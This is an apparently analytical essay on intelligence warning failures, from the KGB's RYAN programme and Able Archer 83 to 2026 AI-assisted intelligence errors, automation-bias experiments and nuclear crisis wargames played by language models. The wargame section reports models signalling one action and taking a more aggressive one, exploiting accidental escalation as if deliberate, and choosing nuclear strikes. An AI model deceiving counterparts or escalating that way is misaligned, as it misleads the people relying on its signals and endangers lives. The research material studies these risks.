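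According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the search grew from 20 tasks sent to the KGB's London office in February 1983 to seven binders of possible indicators that October, and then to a catalogue of 292 indicators. East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, thought it could cover 226 of them to some degree.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) divides the signs into political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic areas. Some are sensible, such as nuclear warheads leaving storage. Others include many official cars parked at the White House, officials leaving dinners early, blood drives in the suburbs and the mass slaughter of livestock. The catalogue assigns no weights to the signs and lists the parked cars in the same section as the order to launch missiles.

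Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) that General Lev Shapkin of the KGB warned in August 1984 against being deceived by a large number of signs. About a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without most of the listed preparations. The KGB therefore wanted to include only signs that were indispensable to an attack. The catalogue hardly met that standard, since it listed the slaughter of cattle, which the United States did not need to carry out before launching its missiles.

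Even a list that met Shapkin's standard would have been more useful for ruling out an attack than for predicting one. Suppose American leaders would always meet at the White House before a first strike. An empty car park would then be good evidence that no strike was coming, but a full one would prove little, because leaders also meet over budgets and hostage crises, and the catalogue does not include how often the car park was full in ordinary weeks.

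The catalogue lists only signs of preparation, with no entries for evidence that the West is holding back. A week after Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them it had no such intention. An officer could have reported such an assurance, but it would not have matched any entry in the catalogue.

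Some entries also dismiss innocent explanations in advance. For example, museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", and troops might stay in garrison under the pretext of exercises. Other indicators could be reactions to Soviet behaviour, such as closer surveillance of Soviet citizens or the expulsion of Soviet officials. If KGB officers spied more aggressively to find signs of war, their hosts might expel some of them, and the expulsions would count as further signs.

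### Reporting signs that nobody believed

From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that none of the London political officers who concentrated on RYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their own office was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

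Oleg Gordievsky, an officer in the London station, was secretly working for Britain. Schaefer and colleagues quote his description of RYAN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment." Officers had to report alarming information even if they were sceptical of it, and headquarters became alarmed by the reports and demanded more. The Nuclear Museum quotes Gordievsky recalling moments when the London operation, under a chief who sometimes drank, "more closely resembled the Marx Brothers than Dr. Strangelove."

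Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an attack is coming, and officers would send an alarming report in 95 percent of such cases. If they also send one in 5 percent of quiet fortnights, an alarming report raises the chance of attack to about 16 percent. If Moscow's demands lead them to send one in 80 percent of quiet fortnights, it raises the chance to only about 1.2 percent. A reader in Moscow who still assumes the 5 percent rate will put the chance at about 16 percent.

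Secrecy made it harder for officers to correct the system. Under the 1984 plans that Wolf recorded, officers abroad would receive assignments derived from the list of indicators but not the list itself, partly to avoid "boilerplate language". This was a reasonable precaution against officers copying the list back to Moscow, but it also kept them from pointing out which indicators made little sense.

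RYAN's monthly reports continued until April 1989, after the danger had faded and well after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The later reports could be sober, however. One on a 1987 NATO exercise said that the alliance had only "simulated" the switch from peace to war.

### The Able Archer exercise

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the exercise's storyline, in which fighting between the superpowers' clients in the Middle East grew into a Soviet offensive in Europe. On November 8 or 9, Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its intelligence officers in Western Europe about a nonexistent alert at American bases. According to Gordievsky, the telegrams implied that the countdown to a first strike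 might have begun.

The Soviets had reasons for concern. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill. Soviet planners had long expected NATO to attack under cover of an exercise, and this one was unusual because it used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and its script moved forces through several stages of alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that the wider set of manoeuvres included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 soldiers. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

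The KGB thought NATO would need seven to ten days to go from a decision to an attack, so Moscow had days to interpret the exercise. Soviet forces suspended nearly all flights in the region from November 4 to 10, apparently to keep aircraft ready for combat. They moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The alert apparently ended on November 11, the last day of the exercise.

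It went no further partly because the Americans did not respond. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw evidence of the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the readiness of Western forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". They also did not know the full extent of the alert, which became known only two weeks after the exercise. The pause in flights did not look abnormal at first because it overlapped with a Soviet holiday, and American analysts had assumed that Soviet units they had no information about were not on alert.

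Better detection could have made the outcome worse or better. Software that flagged the Soviet alert within minutes might have prompted NATO to take visible precautions during the exercise. It might also have shown Washington that the exercise was frightening Moscow early enough to scale it back.

### Was the war scare real?

In May 1984 a US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was mostly propaganda. The next month William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a memo with a different view. It cited some expensive Soviet measures, such as withdrawing military support for the harvest and keeping troops in service longer, as costly signals that made Moscow's fear more believable. Reagan reportedly found the events "really scary". Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, had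 trouble believing that Moscow could fear an American attack because he knew the idea was preposterous.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. It concluded that the fear was genuine and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It mainly criticized the 1984 estimate for settling on one explanation. The board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate its probability and say how much harm wrongly rejecting it would cause.

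The historian Simon Miles (2020) disputes the danger, arguing in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that the Warsaw Pact observed the exercise calmly. East German files support the first claim. The KGB created its main RYAN division only in July 1984, and in August it was still planning the technology to evaluate indicators in real time. The Stasi began systematic collection in 1985.

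The board's case also rests on the grounded aircraft, the moved warheads and the intelligence flights, which Miles's argument about RYAN's readiness does not explain away. But the board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge, and US intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. The government has also blacked out much of the military evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Politics further complicates the record. According to the CIA, the Kremlin used the scare for domestic purposes, and Margaret Thatcher used it to influence Reagan's thinking.

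The evidence best supports a position between the two. Some Soviet commanders probably took real precautions against a surprise attack. But the public record does not show that the Politburo came close to ordering such an attack itself, or that RYAN's computer or indicators caused the alert. The evidence that RYAN distorted reporting is stronger, because Gordievsky described it as an insider and the KGB's own catalogue shows how one-sided the search was.

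### Israel before October 7, 2023

Israeli intelligence failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. According to the New York Times, Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported suspicious training. The night before the attack, dozens of phones in Gaza switched to Israeli SIM cards. Officers had seen this before without an attack following.

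Israel therefore had months to act on some of the signs and hours to act on the last ones, but it did not correct its error before the attack began at about 6:30 a.m. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in 2025, blamed a long-standing belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and could not carry out its plan.

Reliance on automated sensors contributed more to the failure to defend the border than to the failure of warning, since people received the most important warnings and rejected them. Israel had built a fence with cameras, radar and remotely operated guns, and its commanders thought they could hold the border with few troops. Hamas used drones to disable cameras, communications towers and guns in the first minutes, which left many units unable to see where the fighters were. Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had reportedly stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios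 because it considered this a waste of effort. Some Israeli critics also say the unit had favoured new technology over knowledge of Arabic and of Hamas.

Hamas helped create the belief that misled Israeli officials. It stayed out of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and the officials took this as evidence that it wanted calm. But staying out required little sacrifice from Hamas, so a group planning an attack could have done the same. Software designed to detect restraint would have recorded it accurately and might have made the officials more confident in the wrong conclusion.

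## Has AI-assisted intelligence already brought states close to a clash?

According to one news report, it has. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

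A second case, the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on February 28, 2026, did far more harm, but people close to the campaign dispute how much AI had to do with it. Both cases show how a false or outdated finding can look sound by the time it reaches a commander. Neither involved a misread signal, since the ship was sending none and the school strike was a targeting error, but a finding about an opponent's intentions could mislead a commander in the same way.

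### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The error began when an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

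Most accounts call this a hallucination, but the chatbot may instead have drawn a bad inference from real information. A reviewer could catch an invented item by checking the manifest. A bad inference could be harder to catch, because many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps, have both civilian and nuclear uses. If the chatbot linked a real pump to a suspicious intercept, the reviewer would find the pump on the manifest and might agree with the chatbot.

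The mix of sources may also have made the conclusion look better supported than it was. Readers tend to assume that when a finding draws on both intercepts and open sources, each supports it. In this case neither may have supported it, and the connection may have existed only in the chatbot's answer.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The formatting made the false claim harder to spot. Before chatbots, writing such a report took training and time, so readers could treat the format as an index, in Jervis's sense, that a trained person had worked through the evidence. The format is much weaker evidence of that now that software can produce it in seconds.

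Officials learned that AI had helped write the report only when they examined it later. The NGA's "machine-generated" template is meant to prevent such surprises, but a similar rule might not have covered this report. Whitworth introduced the template for products that no person had touched, and an analyst had handled this one.

Distance probably made the claim harder to question. In a later letter to the Pentagon, three senators attributed the report to Special Operations Command Pacific, but the ship was in the Middle East, where Central Command runs American operations. The officers planning the boarding may therefore never have met the analyst.

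Commanders treated the report as accurate. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage where CNN said how many of its sources supported each part of the story.

| Claim | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two |
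| The report "almost started a war" | One |

Many outlets repeated the story within days, but their articles all trace back to the same four people. Counting each article as separate confirmation would repeat the circular-reporting mistake that analysts made over Iraq.

### The check that stopped it

Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. That seems to be a misreading of CNN's text, in which the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the problem.

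The officers' reason for checking the underlying intelligence is not publicly known, but it makes a large difference to how worrying the episode is. If officers always review the intelligence before a boarding, the procedure worked, although very late. If one of them happened to have doubts, then stopping the operation depended on luck, as Petrov's decision did in 1983, because someone else on duty that day might have let it go ahead.

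The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could check them against radar and satellite data. Radar and satellites cannot see into a closed cargo hold, so officials could check the report only by examining the reasoning behind it or by boarding the ship to inspect the cargo.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. According to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, it also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that recent frontier models are less likely to make up results than older and cheaper ones. Outsiders don't know which model the analyst used, so they can't tell whether a better one would have avoided the error. The claim that the report was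 "entirely false" comes from a single source, and no one has published an inspection of the cargo.

### How close was it to a war?

The evidence shows that American forces came close to boarding the ship, but a war would have required further steps, such as a fight on deck or Chinese retaliation. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a significant diplomatic incident, and judged that the error did no more than waste resources because officials caught it in time.

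A similar accusation in 1993 ended peacefully. The United States insisted that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and China denied it. Inspectors eventually searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. American intelligence made this mistake without AI. But in 1993 the two governments had weeks to negotiate an inspection, and the United States was not at war with Iran.

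Chinese officials could also have misread an armed boarding in 2026. They could probably have learned what the ship was carrying from its owner. If the cargo was harmless, they would have known that the American accusation was false, and would have had to decide whether Washington had made a mistake or wanted a pretext. Past experience would have inclined them to suspect a pretext. When American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington blamed outdated maps and databases, but many people in China refused to believe it was an accident.

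### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that Central Command did not immediately respond either.

In a letter, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wanted the inquiry to cover the ship, the Minab strike and any other serious failures the government had not disclosed. They were especially concerned about AI errors that might prompt "a kinetic action against a nuclear-armed adversary." The letter cites public reports of both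 incidents, so it doesn't independently confirm either one.

Chinese state media reacted mildly. Two days after CNN's story, Feng presented the episode in the Global Times as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the paper that the countries could set up mechanisms to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and that this would not require sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. That is good advice, but an analyst could think this checking had already been done when a chatbot drew on both intercepts and open sources.

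Timing may partly explain the mild tone. By September the ship had long since resumed its voyage, and Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington. The article is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted in the spring, with American troops on the deck of a Chinese ship.

### No common standard for checking AI-generated intelligence

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when identifying and selecting targets. Different parts of the government use different tools, under different orders and safety standards. The Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. But requiring traceability doesn't determine who must open the original manifest before a report goes out, or whether the report must mention the chatbot.

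The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes the gap more important because it aims to give three million military and civilian personnel direct access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. Letting units experiment also has advantages, since a headquarters can't know in advance which uses will work.

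However, units share intelligence reports, and a reader in one command may not know what checks the author's unit requires. Suppose ten units each send out 100 AI-assisted reports. Five check every claim, and 1 percent of their reports contain a serious error. The other five check little, and 9 percent of their reports contain one. A commander who can't tell the two groups apart faces a 5 percent risk of a serious error in each report. They must either recheck everything, which wastes the careful units' work, or accept the careless units' reports.

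The three senators blame the administration for this, criticising it for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security, and for treating governance requirements as obstacles to faster adoption. They also wrote that strong standards should ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors. No standard could guarantee that, and reports written entirely by people also contain errors, as when analysts misread the Iraqi tanker trucks.

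The speed was new, though. The case built on the trucks took months to develop and involved many people. In the ship case, a single analyst seems to have been able to go from a question to a finished report with little more than a chatbot, which left colleagues fewer chances to object.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school came on the first day of the war. In a July 13 letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gave the reported toll as at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. If that is right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. The senators demanded the Pentagon's complete and unredacted investigation.

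The error was in an old record in a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which still listed the building as a military site when it was already a school, according to CNN reporting cited in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary of press coverage. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of the investigation, which found two central failures: the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note about the school, and its computer systems did not communicate with each other.

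Commanders may also have had a more general warning. In July 2026 CNN reported that they had bypassed warnings about stale intelligence. A newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted describes the databases as "severely out of date", but this is second-hand evidence, and the allegation needs support from the full investigation.

Even a commander who took such a warning seriously would have had trouble acting on it. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. If 1 percent of military buildings change their use each year, about 10 percent of ten-year-old records would be wrong, or nearly 100 in a list of 1,000. A warning that the databases are old applies equally to every target, so the commander would have to recheck all of them, which would take 500 hours of work at half an hour each. If the software displayed the age of each record, and only 100 targets depended on records more than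 ten years old, checking those would take 50 hours.

A confidence score would not have exposed the problem either, because it covers only the detection of the building, not the database entry about who uses it.

### Was AI to blame for the strike?

AI came under strong suspicion within days, partly because the Pentagon was publicly quarreling with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strike.

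*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people for the strike. According to Air Force Times, they pointed to outdated data that people had curated and fed to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thought it had almost certainly hit the coordinates it was given. He thought the main problem was how close a military object was to the school.

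The senators, by contrast, described an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated geographical data. The two descriptions are compatible, since people supplied and maintained the bad record, the software used it, and people approved the result. The disagreement is mostly about whether a platform that passes on an outdated record without indicating its age has failed or has done what its users asked.

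The Belgrade bombing shows that an outdated database can cause a disaster without AI. AI may still have contributed in Minab by raising the pace, because staff who must approve hundreds of targets in a day have less time to look for one analyst's note. This is an inference, and no public evidence shows that staff working more slowly would have found the note. Connecting separate databases is one of Maven's purposes, and better software might also have prevented the strike by attaching the note to the target.

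Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Maven had been changed after the strike. To prevent a repeat, the changes would have to ensure that the person who approves a target sees the age of the record and any analyst's objection.

An outdated record could distort a crisis signal in much the same way. Suppose a government moves its missiles out of a border base to show restraint and turns the buildings over to civilians. If the opponent's database still lists the site as a missile base, its software may count delivery trucks as military activity, and the withdrawal could look like a build-up.

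## What happens when people and language models judge an opponent in experiments?

The officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship in spring 2026 believed a chatbot's mistake until late in the operation. One case can't show how often people believe such mistakes, but experiments give a better idea because the researchers know the right answer and can choose when the machine gives a wrong one. Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of hostile countries, which produces a record of what each model expected its opponent to do and what the opponent then did.

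### Do people trust a machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output more readily than its reliability justifies and to overlook evidence against it. It leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (errors of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when its record is good.

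Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

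In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in training.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. Their reliance on the AI depended on their background with the technology, a combination of knowledge, experience and familiarity. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

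Switching could be the right choice, since the advice was often right. The top of the scale also had few people on it, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who had got none right. This simpler result may matter more in a crisis, because few leaders ever get to practice judging an adversary's intentions with feedback.

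### Cadets and serving personnel

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could find the right answer from the picture.

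When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background and practice scores. These switches occurred in 3.9 percent of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and 9.0 percent of the public's. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested AI as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

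Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because the count appears to include cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch. According to the paper, the count covers only rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (about 524, given 236 cadets, five rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions).

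The cadets had not yet served as officers, and they were better at the task from the start, with 77 percent accuracy during practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The public answered in 2022, when AI tools were less familiar. A more serious limit for crisis signals is that the experiment could not test errors of omission, such as an officer missing an opponent's withdrawal because software failed to flag it. Participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice.

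A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel came closer to real operations by using a replica of an AI targeting system the military uses. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the officers would catch a wrong report.

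The Israeli result is reassuring about targeting, but it may not apply to warnings of attack, which none of these experiments tested. Doubting a machine's recommendation to strike is cautious because a wrong strike kills people, whereas doubting its warning of an attack could leave the country unprepared. The same fear of causing harm could therefore lead an officer to reject a target and accept a false alarm.

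### An AI adviser in a Taiwan crisis

Participants in the aircraft experiments worked alone and had seconds to decide, while national leaders usually have advisers and at least a few hours. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise that Chivvis and Kavanagh ran at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in which technology and regional experts worked through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan.

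The organisers offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that would propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how it worked. They wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations before trusting them, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow a decision down because it produces more material that someone has to check. The government could lose the initiative as a result, but its leaders could also gain time to question their assumptions.

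The experts might be less cautious under a tight deadline or when using a system with an excellent reputation. One participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, since less confident colleagues might hesitate to contradict it. The AI might also be biased towards the outlook of the department that built it. The Pentagon has more money for such systems than the State Department, so military advice could gain influence.

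In the exercise, the experts also received intelligence that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed people from the process. A government might do that openly to commit itself to responding, since fear can't stop a program from responding automatically. But the experts struggled to tell whether a person or a program had chosen each Chinese move, and therefore what the move revealed about Beijing's intentions.

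Chivvis and Kavanagh expect policymakers to treat an AI system's aggressive act as intended, even though it could be a malfunction. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the adversary's weapon used AI than if it had only a human operator.

The exercise is useful mainly as a source of ideas. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't say how many experts took part, and they describe no comparison group that worked without the assistant. Because the assistant was hypothetical, the experts never had to decide whether to believe a specific, plausible answer from it.

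### Early wargames with language models

Researchers were testing machines as players in wargames before language models became common. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) cites a 2020 deterrence wargame in which AI-enabled systems understood human signals poorly, which made escalation more likely.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran games in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and foreign policy decisions for invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated by a statistically significant amount early in the games. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action.

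The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

The models in the 2024 studies are long obsolete, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Stronger reasoning ability did not reduce it. Later researchers have also improved the tests, with longer games in which models can build a reputation and repeated runs that show whether an answer is stable.

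### How the nuclear crisis game works

The most detailed of the newer studies is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more nuclear weapons, while State Beta has a far larger army and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable. The seven crisis scenarios include a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a threat to the regime's survival. Four of them have a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

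In each turn, the model first assesses the situation and the opponent's credibility. It then forecasts the opponent's next action and rates its confidence in that forecast. Finally, it chooses a signal declaring its intended action and an actual action, which may differ. Both players choose at the same time, and neither receives the other's signal until the following turn.

The actions form a ladder of 30 options. The models see only the descriptions, while the game uses hidden numbers to score them. These are some of the rungs:

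| Action | Hidden value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to start line | 0 |
| Limited military probing | 50 |
| Maximum conventional effort | 100 |
| Nuclear signalling | 125 |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 |
| Expanded nuclear campaign | 725 |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 850 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 |

The player who acts more forcefully generally gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead wins outright, and in scenarios with a deadline, whoever holds more territory at the end wins. A player who holds back while the other presses forward therefore loses territory, and players get no reward for keeping the peace.

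Payne also built accidents into the games. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the player chose, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. The players could have explained that the escalation was accidental, but they sometimes exploited the confusion instead. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation might pass for part of a deliberate strategy.

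### How well did the models predict each other?

Payne scored each forecast by subtracting the value of the predicted action from the value of the action the opponent took. In one game, Claude expected GPT-5.2 to make a nuclear demonstration (250), but it made a strategic nuclear threat (850), so the error was +600. A positive error means the forecaster underestimated the opponent's aggression, and a negative error means the forecaster overestimated it.

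The table combines Payne's accuracy scores with his figures on misperception.

| Model | Average size of error | Average error, counting direction | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error when underestimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66 percent | +172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59 percent | +135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51 percent | +179 |

GPT-5.2 tended to predict less aggression than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted more. Claude's average error was only −6 points, partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. When it underestimated an opponent, it was off by 172 points on average.

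Payne connects these patterns to Jervis's work on misperception. GPT-5.2 sometimes seemed to assume that its opponent reasoned as it did. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 put this down to "poor self-calibration". But Claude's behaviour followed a pattern, matching its signals 84 percent of the time at the lower levels of the ladder and exceeding them in 60 to 70 percent of cases at higher levels. Its opponents could see the record of its recent turns but still failed to adjust.

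The scoring measures surprise at nuclear escalation much better than it measures whether a model recognises restraint. A forecast counts as accurate if it falls within 50 points of the opponent's actual move. If a model predicted that the opponent would send raiding parties over the border, and the opponent instead withdrew all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, the forecast would still count as accurate. Mistaking one kind of nuclear threat (850) for another (950) is a 100-point error, twice as large.

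The models also rarely showed restraint that an opponent could have recognised. None of them chose any of the eight options below zero, which range from a symbolic concession to surrender. They returned to the start line only 45 times, in 6.9 percent of their choices. This is partly because concessions lose territory under the rules, but the rules did not make escalation inevitable. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

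### A reputation for restraint, then a nuclear strike

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games that had no deadline. It usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents correctly judged that it would hold back, and took advantage by pressing forward. In the earlier examples, by contrast, restraint went unseen because of missing images or dropped sentences. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games.

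GPT-5.2's game against Gemini in the regime survival scenario shows the change most clearly. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 mostly threatened more than it did. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional operation. On turn 19, when it held less territory than Gemini and the deadline was one turn away, it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose that action. The accident rule then raised its choice to strategic nuclear war, which ended the game.

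Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a maximum conventional effort, because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. The forecast was 625 points below what GPT-5.2 chose and 900 points below what actually happened.

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, though he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. The reasoning he quotes from turn 19 is about losing on territory with almost no time left, and it doesn't mention a plan to lull Gemini. GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets. The record would look the same if GPT-5.2 had sincerely preferred restraint until the deadline changed its incentives. Gemini mistakenly treated past restraint as a fixed trait, much as Israeli officials did with Hamas before October 2023.

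GPT-5.2's last signal was also honest, but the game delivers signals a turn late, so Gemini made its forecast without seeing it. The case therefore can't show whether Gemini would have believed a clear warning.

In another game against GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real move towards a strategic strike. Gemini still forecast only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 went much further. Anyone who read only the forecast would have missed the doubt, just as a leader does when a summary drops an analyst's caveat.

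A caveat about the intelligence may have helped restrain Claude in one of its games. In the first-strike scenario, players are told that the opponent may launch within hours and that intelligence agencies are highly confident of this. Claude pointed out that its briefing also rated confidence in the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps", and it opened by returning its forces to the start line. Gemini, playing the same scenario against GPT-5.2, chose strategic nuclear war by turn 4. Two games can't show that the caveat caused the difference, but Claude gave it as a reason.

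Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. Each deadline also belongs to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Some of the stories also strongly encourage escalation. Players read in the first-strike scenario that success requires "decisive nuclear action", and in the regime survival scenario that "all options must be considered". At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and some of that surely reflects the prompts and the rules.

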